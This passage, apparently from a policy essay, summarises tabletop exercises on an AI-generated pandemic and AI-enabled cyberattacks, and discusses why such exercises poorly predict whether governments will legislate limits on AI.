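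Another report, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escaped and caused a pandemic. Players had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups that might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better detection of biological threats. That may well be the right priority, but it also fits the prediction that a disaster involving AI need not lead to limits on AI. In the European exercises, officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

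Exercises like these are better at exposing missing plans than at predicting laws. In the four American runs about the cyberattack, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players also didn't have to deal with voters, lobbyists or hostile party leaders. After the real break-ins of 2026, Congress could not agree on a law, even though the AI companies themselves had identified the models responsible and so removed the uncertainty about blame that had divided the players.
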